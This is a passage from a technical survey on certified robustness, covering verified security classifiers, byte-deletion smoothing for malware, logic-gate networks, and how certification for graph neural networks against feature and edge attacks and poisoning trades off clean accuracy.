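The dataset may also be unusually easy. Monotone tree ensembles, which are robust to any insertion, had a false-positive rate of about 1.8% on the same PDFs. Chen and colleagues report that the monotonicity restriction lowered the detection rate by 13%, to 62%, in earlier work on more than 1.1 million executable programs.

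### Guarantees for every input

Certifying each test file gives little assurance about new kinds of malware, which may not resemble the test set. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) train classifiers whose guarantees hold for every possible input. They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can easily set it to any value, such as the name of a hash function in a web page that secretly mines cryptocurrency. One property requires that if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an item is malicious, no change to the item's low-cost features can make the classifier label it harmless. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so the property holds if changing those features can never lower a score by more than that.

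Other properties limit the size of a single feature's effect or fix the effect's direction. For small changes to all features at once, the distance is the largest change to any feature, measured in that feature's standard deviations.

The classifier is a sum of logical rules, similar to a tree ensemble but more flexible, rather than an ordinary neural network. Training alternates between adding rules and repairing them. A solver searches for two inputs that violate a property, training adds a constraint that rules out the violation, and this repeats until the solver proves that no violations remain.

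On a dataset of Twitter spam accounts, a classifier with five such properties had a true-positive rate 5.4% lower than XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and a false-positive rate 0.1% higher. It therefore lost accuracy mostly by missing spam rather than by raising false alarms. XGBoost is a different kind of model, so the comparison is closer to measuring the loss against the best available model than the loss from certifying the same model.

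### Deleting bytes

All the malware features so far have a fixed number of columns. RS-Del (2023) instead takes a program's raw bytes and classifies copies of the program with some bytes deleted at random. It uses a fixed deletion rate, and Huang and colleagues later extended it to adjustable rates.

The certificate is the same as the one described for deleted words, except that it deletes bytes. Certifying 100 byte edits requires a deletion rate of at least 99.3%, even if the vote is unanimous. At that rate, each copy of a million-byte file keeps about 6,900 bytes. Certifying 1,000 edits reduces this to about 690. As with long texts, whether a detector stays accurate depends on how much evidence these fragments contain.

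A large radius in bytes can still be small for an attacker, who can often add thousands of unused bytes to a program without changing what it does. Chen and colleagues' insertion property for PDFs does not limit how much an attacker can insert, but it depends on features that summarise the file's structure.

### Networks built from logic gates

Most of the methods above change how a model trains so that a solver or a bound can certify it. Another option is to choose a model that is easy to verify from the start. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces neurons with logic gates that combine two yes-or-no inputs. Training selects the type of each gate but leaves the connections fixed. Each number in a numerical column becomes up to 20 yes-or-no values, which record how many thresholds it exceeds.

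The score for a class is the number of its output gates that are on, and the model's confidence is the winning class's share of all output gates that are on. Kresse and colleagues prove that whenever confidence exceeds some threshold, no similar input gets a different class. Because the network is a logical formula, they write two copies of it and require that their inputs be similar and their predicted classes differ. They then pass the result to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the property holds for all inputs.

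On Adult, Kresse and colleagues' three-layer logic gate networks reached 82.6% accuracy with 150 output gates and 83.4% with 300. Ruoss and colleagues' normally trained networks reached about 83%, which suggests that logic gate networks lose little accuracy, although the two groups prepared the data differently. Kresse and colleagues report accuracies similar to or higher than those of conventional networks in earlier work on the same kind of guarantee. However, they did not train an unrestricted network on their own data, so the accuracy lost by restricting the network to logic gates is unknown.

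The gain in verification is clearer. For fairness with respect to gender or ethnicity, the solver found the lowest safe confidence threshold within eight hours for all networks except the larger ones on German Credit. Kresse and colleagues cite a study of conventional networks in which a direct encoding verified only one network, even with three days allowed for each. More accurate gate networks take longer to verify, because enlarging the output layer raises accuracy the most but also slows the solver the most.

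A proof can also be correct but apply to no valid inputs. When Kresse and colleagues allowed each numerical column in the Adult dataset to change by four or five steps, the solver still returned a safe confidence threshold, but no valid input could reach it.

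## What do deterministic bounds cost graph neural networks?

A graph neural network classifies each item partly by the items connected to it, so changing one applicant's income can affect the predictions for others, which does not happen in a table. A certificate therefore has to cover changes to many records at once. Even so, training for such certificates has hardly lowered clean accuracy in the published experiments, most of which use small citation graphs.

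### Nodes, edges and messages

A graph consists of nodes, such as people or documents, and edges that connect them. In node classification, a model receives the whole graph but the classes of only a few nodes, and it predicts the classes of the others. In a citation graph, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each node has yes-or-no features that record which words the paper contains, and the classes are research topics.

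Graph neural networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them with its own, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and usually applies ReLU. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common version, combines the vectors in a weighted sum that gives less weight to nodes with many connections. After two layers, the prediction for a node depends on every node up to two steps away. If each node has ten neighbours, a prediction can depend on up to 100 other nodes, and changing one node can affect the predictions for up to 100 others.

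An attacker can change a node's features, for example by rewriting an account's profile, or its edges, by linking the account to others. Researchers usually limit both the changes per node (the local budget) and the changes in the whole graph (the global budget). If the only limit were a local budget of 28 words per paper, an attacker could change 2,800 words among a paper's 100 neighbours. A global budget alone would let the attacker make all the changes to one paper and alter it beyond recognition.

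The certificates below cover only evasion, not poisoning of the graph before training.

### Certifying feature changes

In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) developed the first certificate for graph neural networks. It covers changes to binary features and assumes the edges stay fixed. The certificate depends on the smallest lead that the predicted class could have over a rival class after such changes. Computing this lead exactly is impractical because the features are discrete and ReLU makes the problem non-convex, so they relax both constraints.

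When a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, they replace ReLU with linear bounds like those used for text, except that two lower limits (zero and the input itself) apply at once, so the permitted region is a triangle. They also let each feature take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that this second relaxation doesn't loosen the bound, because the relaxed problem always has a worst case in which every feature is 0 or 1.

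A standard solver could handle the resulting linear program, but only slowly for many nodes. Zügner and Günnemann instead use its dual, a companion problem in which any permitted values of the variables give a valid lower bound on the lead. One fixed choice of values is usually good enough. Compared with optimising the variables, it lowered the average number of feature changes they could certify by 0.54 on the citation graph Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed, which are also citation graphs.

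Drawing the triangles requires limits on each neuron's input, which depend on both budgets. Suppose a neuron weights one neighbour by 0.5 and another by 0.2. Changing single words of the first neighbour can raise the neuron's input by 3, 2 or 1 before weighting, and changing single words of the second can raise it by 4, 4 or 1. With a local budget of two words per neighbour, the largest weighted effects are 1.5 and 1.0 for the first neighbour and 0.8 and 0.8 for the second. A global budget of three words allows only the three largest of these effects, so the input can rise by at most 3.3, compared with 4.1 under the local budget alone.

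If the bound doesn't certify a node, the same calculation gives a set of feature changes to try. These changes often alter the real network's prediction, which proves that the node isn't robust. For normally trained networks, at most 30% of nodes remained undecided at any global budget.

### Accuracy after robust training

Zügner and Günnemann train on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for any node whose guaranteed lead is below a target. The target for labelled nodes is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% worst-case confidence when there are two classes. The penalty is zero once a node reaches its target, so it doesn't push the network to become more certain.

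The penalty can also use the 90% of nodes that have no labels, because a prediction can be stable whether or not it is correct. For these nodes, training takes the network's current prediction as the class to protect and sets a lower target of about 0.4, which corresponds to 60% confidence.

The table gives results for a GCN with one hidden layer of 32 units, averaged over five random splits. Clean accuracy is for unlabelled nodes. The certified share is for all nodes, with a global budget of 12 feature changes and a local budget of 1% of the features (about 29 on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed). All figures are percentages.

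| Data | Nodes | Clean, normal training | Clean, robust training | Certified, normal training | Certified, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 67 | 68 | 17 | 76 |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 83 | 83 | 54 | 91 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 86 | 86 | 15 | 63 |

PubMed provides the strongest evidence that the loss is small. It has about 17,700 unlabelled nodes, so sampling error is about half a point, and the rounded figures rule out a loss of a full point. The gain on Citeseer is too small to show that robust training improves accuracy.

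The result depends on the loss function and the budget. When Zügner and Günnemann trained on the worst-case loss alone, as Gowal and colleagues did in the final stage of training some image networks, clean accuracy on PubMed fell to 84%. Training with a budget of 48 changes instead of 12 lowered clean accuracy on Citeseer from 68% to 66%, one point below normal training. These losses are small compared with the 8 points that Jia and colleagues' text network lost.

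Overfitting probably explains part of the difference. The normally trained GCN classified 100% of Citeseer's labelled nodes correctly but only 67% of the others. Only about 330 papers are labelled, so a penalty on sensitivity may help by discouraging the network from relying on words that happen to fit the training data. After robust training for 12 changes, the GCN still classified 99% of labelled nodes correctly, whereas Jia and colleagues' certified network could not fit its training reviews. The GCN's accuracy on labelled nodes did not fall substantially until the budget reached 48 changes, when it was 87%.

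Neighbours also provide redundant evidence, so changing a few words in a paper matters less when many neighbouring papers suggest the same topic. Zügner and Günnemann measured each node's neighbourhood purity, the share of nodes within two steps that the model assigns to the same class as the node. On the Cora-ML citation network, almost all nodes certified against 50 or more word changes had a purity of at least 80%.

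The certified shares are higher than they would be for papers not seen in training, because training used the same unlabelled nodes that the certificates later cover. When Zügner and Günnemann applied the penalty only to labelled nodes, the certified share was 54% on Citeseer, 74% on Cora-ML and 62% on PubMed. The shares also include wrong predictions. On Cora-ML, the robust network classifies about 85% of all nodes correctly and has certificates for 91%, so at least 6% of nodes have a certificate for the wrong class.

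*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) proposes another bound for feature changes, based on polyhedra (sets with flat faces). The method is also suitable for training, and it can bound how many nodes remain robust under a single attack on the whole graph. Certificates for single nodes don't give this number directly, because each one assumes the attacker uses the entire attack budget on that node.

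### Certifying edge changes

Edge changes are harder to bound than feature changes because they make the connection weights uncertain in every layer, as well as the vectors those weights multiply. When only features change, the weights stay fixed. Removing one edge also changes the weights of a node's other edges.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, avoid this problem by choosing a model that uses the edges only once. A neural network first computes class scores for each node from that node's own features. The model then averages these scores over the graph, using weights from personalised PageRank. These weights come from a random walk that starts at the node to be classified. At each step, the walk follows a random edge with probability α and otherwise returns to the start. A node's weight is the share of time that the walk spends there.

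Suppose α = 0.85 and a paper's own words give the correct class a lead of 1 over its rival. The paper has edges to three others, whose leads are 2, 2 and −1, and each of those links only to papers with the same lead as its own. The final lead is

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1.

If the attacker removes one of the two edges to papers with a lead of 2, the final lead falls to 0.15 + 0.85 × ½, or 0.575. Removing both lowers it to −0.7 and changes the prediction. The prediction is therefore robust if the attacker can remove one edge per node, but not two.

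In a real graph, the attacker can rewire every node on the walk. The final lead is the walker's average reward if each visit to a node gives a reward equal to that node's lead. Finding the worst graph is therefore a Markov decision process, a standard problem of choosing an action in each state to maximise or minimise a long-run reward. Here the attacker chooses which edges to change at each node. Bojchevski and Günnemann's algorithm computes the expected reward from every node, changes the edges that lower it most within each local budget, and repeats until nothing changes.

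With only local budgets, this finds the exact worst case, so every node gets either a certificate or a successful attack. The worst graph for a given pair of classes is the same whichever node the walker starts from, so a few dozen runs are enough to check every node in a graph with seven classes. A global budget makes the problem NP-hard, because a change at one node leaves fewer for the others. In that case, a linear program gives a lower bound.

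Restricting the choice to PageRank models need not reduce accuracy much. Bojchevski and Günnemann chose these models for their strong results in node classification, and their version performs about as well as the original. Lowering α to give nearby nodes more weight made predictions considerably more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

They also trained the model to keep the correct class ahead of the others under attack. On Citeseer, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.70 with normal training to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss function. The share of certified nodes increased by around 13% at the attack strength used in training. At that strength, the attacker could remove all but one of each node's edges, apart from a fixed set that kept the graph connected. They trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, so the higher F1 score may again reflect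 less overfitting. The result also covers one small graph and an attacker who can only remove edges. Models were less robust when the attacker could add edges too.

In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann extended certification to edge changes in GCNs, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) notes. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann object that all three of these early certificates cover either features or edges, but not both, and work for only a small class of models. They instead propose a form of randomized smoothing for sparse graphs.

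### Verifying ordinary networks

More recent deterministic work has mostly extended what verifiers can prove about trained networks. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which handles changes to both features and edges. It supports networks that combine neighbours by sum, mean or maximum, whereas earlier exact verifiers supported only sums.

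GNNev first computes lower and upper limits on the value of every unit. Suppose a node takes the mean of three neighbours whose values lie between 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 3 and 5. An attacker can make one change: remove the second or third neighbour, or add one of two new ones. The new neighbours' values lie between −3 and 4 and between −2 and 2. A simple method that lets the attacker combine these changes freely gives limits of −1.67 and 3.33 for the mean. GNNev allows only one change and gets tighter limits of 0.5 and 3.25.

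GNNev then uses a solver to check whether any permitted change can alter the prediction. The first check covers only the last layer, with the computed limits on its inputs. If no values within those limits change the prediction, the node is robust and the search can stop. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer, which brings in more of the graph, and runs the solver again. The result is exact once every layer is included.

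Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks against an attacker who could remove up to two edges. GNNev took at most 40 seconds per node on Cora and 120 on Citeseer. These times come from a comparison with an older verifier, in which both tools checked only whether one particular class could score higher than the predicted one. With six or seven classes, this is a weaker guarantee than robustness against all the other classes, which Liu and colleagues checked in their other experiments.

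For added edges, the verifier is exact only over a list of possible edges that the user supplies. Liu and colleagues sampled a few for each node, but an attacker who can link to any account has many more options. The method slows down quickly as the list grows.

In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) replace the powerful solver with fast partial solvers that may leave an individual query undecided. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting tool, RobLight, is faster than GNNev, but RobLight covers only edge changes and does not produce a proof that another program can check.

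In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) certify networks that model power grids. Each edge in these graphs is a transmission line with features such as conductance. Their tool, GNNV, represents all permitted node and edge features as a set and passes it through the network. It computes the linear steps exactly and encloses the result of each ReLU in a slightly larger set. The certificate holds if the final set lies within the safe range.

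GNNV gave tighter guarantees than an earlier tool, CORA, on two sets of protein graphs and verified networks at perturbation sizes where CORA failed. Its certificates cover changes to a transmission line's features but not adding or removing a line. Two of the three power-grid tasks predict quantities such as voltages, so classification accuracy does not apply to them.

Using any of these verifiers on an ordinary network leaves its clean accuracy unchanged, but no verifier can certify a node that isn't robust. At a budget of 12 feature changes, Zügner and Günnemann found successful attacks on two-thirds of the nodes in their normally trained Citeseer network. Even a perfect verifier could therefore certify at most about 33% of nodes, compared with 76% after robust training. On Cora-ML, the limit would be about 75%, compared with 91% after robust training.

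Liu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in networks that detect fraud. On a graph of Amazon users, a network that averaged neighbours changed its prediction for 29.1% of nodes when only the length of a username varied, within a range of 1 to 10 characters. For such networks, verification mainly identifies predictions not to trust, and certifying more of them would require a different model or different training.

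### Orthonormal weights

Lipschitz limits are another way to build robustness into a graph network. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) proposes GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices are close to orthonormal, so multiplying by them does not lengthen a vector. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes this as a constraint applied during training.

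Abbahaddou and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability that a feature change of size up to ε moves the output by more than a chosen threshold. The bound is proportional to ε and to the product of the layers' weight norms, so smaller norms give a stronger guarantee. The theorem covers the network's expected behaviour but doesn't certify the prediction for a particular node, because a rare change could still alter that prediction and an attacker would look for it. The paper states that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness, but this can't hold for a single input if the bound only makes attacks unlikely.

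Exactly orthonormal weights would nevertheless allow an ordinary certificate. The usual GCN weighting of neighbours can't increase the total ℓ2 size of a change across the graph, and neither can ReLU, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues' rule then gives a radius of m/√2, where m is the difference between a node's top two scores. Changing 12 yes-or-no features moves the input a distance of √12, so certifying 12 changes would require a score difference of √2 × √12, or about 4.9. If training makes the weights only approximately orthonormal, the certificate must use their actual norms.

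Abbahaddou and colleagues' other bounds are less useful for this purpose. The bound for edge changes grows with the size of the whole graph's feature matrix, so it weakens as the graph gets larger. The bound for graph isomorphism networks, which add up neighbours' vectors without normalising them, stays above zero even when ε is zero, meaning the attacker can change nothing.

The GCORN paper also estimates robustness by sampling altered inputs and tests GCORN against attacks, but neither method proves that a prediction is robust. It reports that GCORN resists attacks better than other defences and maintains accuracy. These results are for an empirical defence, so they do not show how much accuracy a GCN would lose if its weights had to support useful certificates.

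## What do smoothing and voting cost graph neural networks?

Randomized smoothing and split-and-vote methods work with any graph network, unlike deterministic bounds. Smoothing counts the network's answers on noisy copies of the graph, while split-and-vote methods count its answers on separate parts. How much accuracy they lose depends on how much useful information is left in each copy or part. Adding noise to node features lowers accuracy only slightly, but adding noise to edges can make a network almost useless.

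### Why uniform flipping fails

A computer can store a graph as one yes-or-no value for each pair of nodes. The simplest noise flips every value with the same probability. After the usual cleaning, the Cora-ML citation graph has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, so almost all of its 3.9 million pairs are unconnected. Flipping 1% of the values removes about 80 real edges and adds about 39,400 false ones. (Bojchevski and colleagues give 78,961, which counts each pair twice.) The average paper then has about 34 neighbours instead of 6, and about 28 of those are false.

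Random neighbours are harmful because graph networks rely on neighbours being alike. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that 81% of edges in Cora, a citation graph similar to Cora-ML, connect papers on the same topic. With seven equally common topics, a random edge would do so only 14% of the time. If Cora-ML also started at 81%, flipping 1% of its node pairs would lower the share to about 25%.

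A much lower flipping rate would preserve the graph but give almost no certificates. Suppose an attacker adds one edge. At a rate of 1%, the new edge appears in 99% of the altered graph's copies but in 1% of the original's. Only the votes on that 1% show how the network behaves when the edge is present. If 0.5% of all original copies vote for another class, those could all be copies that contain the edge, and the top class could then lose half of the altered copies. A certificate for a single change therefore requires about 99.5% of the votes. At a rate of 0.01%, the noise adds only about 390 false edges, but a certificate requires about 99.995% of the votes.

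### Separate rates for adding and deleting

Bojchevski and colleagues solve this by deleting existing edges with one probability and adding new ones with a much smaller probability. The benefit is clearest when the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and never adds any. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the top class.

If the attacker adds a edges, the noise deletes all of them in a share 0.8ᵃ of the altered copies. Those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original graph, so the top class keeps at least p × 0.8ᵃ of the votes. The prediction cannot change if

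p × 0.8ᵃ > ½.

One added edge requires only 62.5% of the votes, but even a unanimous vote certifies no more than three.

If the attacker instead deletes d edges, the altered graph's copies look like the share 0.8ᵈ of original copies in which the noise had already deleted those edges. In the worst case, all votes for other classes fall within that share, so the certificate requires

1 − p < 0.8ᵈ/2.

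With 99% of the votes, this allows 17 deletions. Certificates against deletion also help if someone has already added false edges to the graph, because deleting those edges gives the clean graph.

When the noise also adds edges, the calculation groups the copies by how many of the attacker's changes the noise flipped. Certifying r changes takes r + 1 groups, regardless of the graph's size. In an earlier method, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

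The same approach works for features, which are also sparse. The average Cora-ML paper contains about 51 of the vocabulary's 2,879 words. Adding and removing words at a uniform rate of 10% gives it about 283 false words. Bojchevski and colleagues found that this was the highest uniform rate that kept accuracy reasonable. The table shows the largest number of changed words they could certify for a GCN at several noise rates, averaged over nodes.

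| Absent words added | Present words removed | Certified removals | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

These certificates cover node classification under evasion attacks, as do those of Zügner and Günnemann, who used convex relaxation to bound a GCN's outputs. On Cora-ML, smoothing certified slightly more nodes than the relaxation did when the attacker could remove words, and fewer when the attacker could add them. Smoothing was applied to a smoothed GCN and the relaxation to an ordinary one, so these differences could reflect the models as well as the certificates.

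### Feature noise and edge noise

Bojchevski and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of a smoothed GCN on Cora-ML for a grid of noise rates, using 10,000 noisy copies and averaging over ten data splits. Adding noise to the features raised accuracy above the unsmoothed network's, while adding noise to the edges lowered it, more so at higher rates.

They compare feature noise to dropout, which randomly hides inputs during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Like robust training, the noise probably reduces overfitting, because the GCN had only 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 in total. Removing 60% of words and adding 1% of the absent ones leaves about 20 real words and 28 false ones per paper, but clean accuracy differed by at most 2% across the rates they used to certify feature changes. The neighbours' words help make up for the missing ones, and the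 vote averages out much of the remaining noise.

Edges offer less redundancy. When the noise deletes 60% of edges, a paper with six neighbours keeps two or three on average, and papers with one or two often lose them all. For a joint certificate against feature and edge changes, Bojchevski and colleagues deleted 40% of existing edges but added new ones at a rate of only 0.002%, or about 79 in all of Cora-ML. They found that added edges were the hardest change to certify, because a few links to another topic can outweigh a typical paper's real neighbours.

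### The option of ignoring edges

A network that uses only a node's own features is unaffected by edge changes, so its clean accuracy is a minimum standard for models with edge certificates. Gosch and colleagues trained such a network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and ordinary graph networks on four citation graphs with 30% of nodes labelled. APPNP, the most accurate of the graph networks, averages class scores over the graph using PageRank weights. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent.

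| Graph | MLP, no edges | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.02 | 78.77 | 85.13 |
| CiteSeer | 70.35 | 67.46 | 72.30 |
| Cora | 67.78 | 76.18 | 83.39 |
| PubMed | 73.09 | 83.66 | 87.49 |

An MLP, which ignores the edges, is 2 to 16 points less accurate than APPNP, though on CiteSeer it is more accurate than the GCN. If smoothing lowers a graph network's accuracy by more than its lead over the MLP, the network is worse than the MLP both on clean inputs and under attack.

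### Uniform noise around one node

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021; not the Wang group that developed CluCERT) use uniform flipping at a rate of 30%. They limit the damage by flipping only pairs that include the node being classified, which leaves the rest of the graph intact. As a result, their certificate covers only changes to that node's own edges, whereas the one from Bojchevski and colleagues covers changes anywhere in the graph.

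The node being classified still ends up with far more false neighbours than real ones. Each of Cora's 2,708 papers has four neighbours on average, and the noise gives the one being classified about 810 false ones. A GCN smoothed this way had a certified accuracy of 55% against 5 changed edges, 50% against 10 and 49% against 15. Wang and colleagues tested 100 papers, so each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The MLP's 67.78% on Cora is well above all three, although it trained on 812 labelled papers instead of 140.

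Lower flipping rates gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of changed edges grew. At a rate of 50%, every possible set of neighbours is equally likely, so the node's edges carry no information and certified accuracy is the same for any number of changes. As Wang and colleagues point out, the smoothed network then uses only node features, so it has the same inputs as the MLP.

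### Classifying whole graphs

In graph classification, the network assigns one label to an entire graph, such as a molecule. Small graphs can tolerate much higher rates of added edges than large ones. A molecule with 18 atoms has only 153 pairs of atoms, so adding 20% of the missing edges creates at most about 30 new ones. The same rate would add almost 800,000 edges to Cora-ML. Bojchevski and colleagues added edges at this rate and deleted 40% of existing edges on MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They could certify a high share of the compounds against added and deleted edges.

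That share includes wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy on MUTAG, using uniform flipping and a network suited to whole graphs. Certified accuracy was 45% against 5 or 10 changed edges and 40% against 15. MUTAG has two classes, so always predicting the more common one would be right at least half the time. Their test set contained about 19 compounds, so one compound changes the result by about 5 points. Neither result gives a useful estimate of the accuracy lost in graph classification.

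### Less noise for the same certificate

Several later defenses against evasion attacks are designed to preserve more of the graph. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) randomly deletes edges without adding any, and applies this noise to networks that learn node representations without labels.

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2022) certifies against an attacker who takes over nodes and may change all of their features. It uses the fact that graph networks pass messages along edges, which ordinary smoothing ignores. It randomly deletes edges and hides nodes, so the attacker's messages often don't reach the node being classified. If the noise deletes half of the edges and hides half of the nodes, a message from a direct neighbour gets through in 25% of copies. As with masked words, only the votes on those copies are at risk, so the prediction is safe if the top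 class has more than 75% of the votes. A message from two steps away along a single path needs a second edge to remain, so it gets through in only 12.5% of copies, and the top class needs more than 62.5% of the votes.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) selects some nodes at random and adds noise only to their features. For images, it selects pixels instead. If it selects 80% of nodes, the remaining 20% keep their exact features in each copy. The method suits defending against an attacker who can change only a few nodes, because that doesn't require noise in every node at once.

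### Repairing noisy graphs

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the noise high and try to repair each noisy copy before the network classifies its nodes. Their most elaborate repair method, SimAug, learns from the training graph which similarities between nodes' features indicate an edge. It then removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between very similar ones, in numbers that match the expected effect of the noise. SimAug computes the similarities once and reuses them for every copy, so repairs take little extra time.

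The certificate remains valid, as it does when a language model fills in masked words, because SimAug uses only the noisy copy and the nodes' features, and this attacker cannot change the features.

On Citeseer, with noise chosen to certify up to 20 added edges, SimAug raised the smoothed GCN's clean accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%. Without SimAug, the network's certified accuracy was also 14.7%. Citeseer has six topics, so that network did no better than guessing, and it probably gave almost every paper the same answer. Lai and colleagues also claim a 437.1% improvement in clean accuracy on Cora-ML. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the starting accuracy must have been below 18.6%. These gains are relative to plain smoothing, which had failed badly, so they don't show how AuditVotes compares with an unsmoothed network.

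For a rough comparison, the ordinary GCN of Gosch and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 67.46% on CiteSeer, and APPNP had 72.30%. SimAug's 70.9% is between the two, so it seems to recover most or all of the loss, though it is also nearly the same as the MLP's 70.35%. SimAug rebuilds edges from node features, so under heavy noise the repaired graph may contain little information beyond those features. The two groups also used different training and test nodes. Lai and colleagues' task was harder because they had about half as many labels and tested on papers absent from the training graph.

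Testing on unseen nodes also measures robustness to evasion better. In most experiments on citation graphs, the network trains on the same graph it later classifies, so it could memorise the clean graph and appear robust to changes in it without being robust for new nodes.

### Discarding uncertain votes

AuditVotes also discards votes in which the network's confidence is below a threshold. With SimAug and this filter, certified accuracy on Citeseer rose to 72.6%. Lai and colleagues state that the certificate remains valid for any filter that uses only the noisy copy, but this is not true in general.

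Suppose the noise deletes 80% of edges and adds none, and the filter keeps only 10% of the noisy copies of the original graph. If all the kept copies vote for the correct class, the paper's theorem certifies the prediction against one added edge. Suppose an attacker then adds an edge, which survives in 20% of the copies, and the network is confident but wrong on all of these. The filter keeps them all, so the wrong class gets votes from 20% of all copies. The correct class gets votes from only 8%, because the filter still discards 90% of the other copies, and the prediction changes despite the certificate.

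CluCERT's filter has the same weakness. Counting each discarded copy as a vote against the top class would fix it but remove much of the filter's benefit. The error is probably small if the filter discards few copies, but the 72.6% cannot count as certified accuracy without this correction. SimAug's 70.9% is clean accuracy, so it does not depend on the theorem.

### Dividing the graph instead of adding noise

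Split-and-vote certificates divide the graph in a fixed way instead of making random copies. GNNCert, an evasion defense that Lai and colleagues build on, assigns each edge to one of k groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of the edge's two nodes into a group number. Each group of edges, together with all the nodes, forms its own graph. A network classifies a node in each graph, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction.

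Adding or deleting one edge changes only one of the k graphs, so it can move at most one vote from the top class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certified number of changes is therefore half the lead, rounded down (ties can lower it by one). If 60 of 80 votes go to the top class and 15 to the runner-up, changing up to 22 edges cannot alter the prediction. The certificate involves no sampling error, but it can never exceed k/2 changes. A strong certificate therefore requires many graphs, each with few edges.

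SimAug can also repair these parts. Lai and colleagues report that it improved GNNCert's clean accuracy on Cora-ML by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9%.

### Certificates against poisoning

Split-and-vote methods defend against poisoning by training a separate network on each part of the training data, so that one false label or edge can affect only one network. Gosch and colleagues used this approach to develop certificates for node classification that cover changes to labels, edges or both. They assign each label or edge to a part by hashing the features of its nodes. They assume the attacker cannot change these features, so changing one label or edge does not move any others to a different part.

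This approach came from image classification, which has far more labelled data to divide. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 parts contains 50. Gosch and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 against 392 false labels. Cora-ML has 843 training labels, so each of 80 parts contains about ten. Gosch and colleagues' training procedure also sets aside half of these to decide when the network performs best, which leaves about five labels for seven topics. If topics were equally common, a network would on average have no examples of about three of them, and it could hardly learn to vote for those.

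The next table shows the clean accuracy of GCNs on Cora-ML by number of parts. Figures marked "about" are approximate values from the paper's text.

| What is divided | Parts | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 78.77 |
| Labels | 80 | about 40 |
| Labels | 100 | just over 20 |
| Labels, with self-training | 80 | about 80 |
| Edges, with self-training | 800 | about 76 |

Dividing the edges without self-training is just as unsuccessful. With 50 parts, each network receives about 160 edges for 2,810 papers, so most papers have no neighbours. With more than about 30 parts, clean accuracy was lower than the MLP's 74.02%. PGNNCert (2025), an earlier split-and-vote method, has the same problem. When Gosch and colleagues ran it with 60 parts, its certified accuracy against edge changes was below the MLP's accuracy on every graph they tried.

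### Self-training within each part

Gosch and colleagues make up for the missing data by generating more within each part. For labels, they first spread the few known ones along the graph's edges and add the 50 strongest guesses per topic. They then train a network on these labels, add its most confident predictions in the same way and train again. On Cora-ML, this turns ten real labels into several hundred. Reversing these steps gave worse results because a network trained on so few labels predicts poorly.

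For edges, they train a network on the sparse part and connect nodes that the network confidently assigns to the same class. They often add many times more edges than the original graph contained, so that an occasional wrong edge matters less. No part uses another part's labels or edges, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote.

Self-training removes almost all of the accuracy loss from certifying against label poisoning. The 80% accuracy in the table is about 1 point above GCN and 5 points below APPNP, both without splitting. With 80 parts, the certificate can cover at most 40 false labels, or 5% of the training labels.

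For edge poisoning, accuracy is about 3 points lower than the GCN's and 9 points lower than APPNP's. The MLP is again the more important comparison, because it is only about 2 points less accurate and false edges cannot affect it. An edge certificate on Cora-ML is therefore useful only while certified accuracy stays within those 2 points of clean accuracy. On PubMed, certified accuracy can fall further before the certificate stops being useful, because edges add more than 10 points to a GCN's accuracy.

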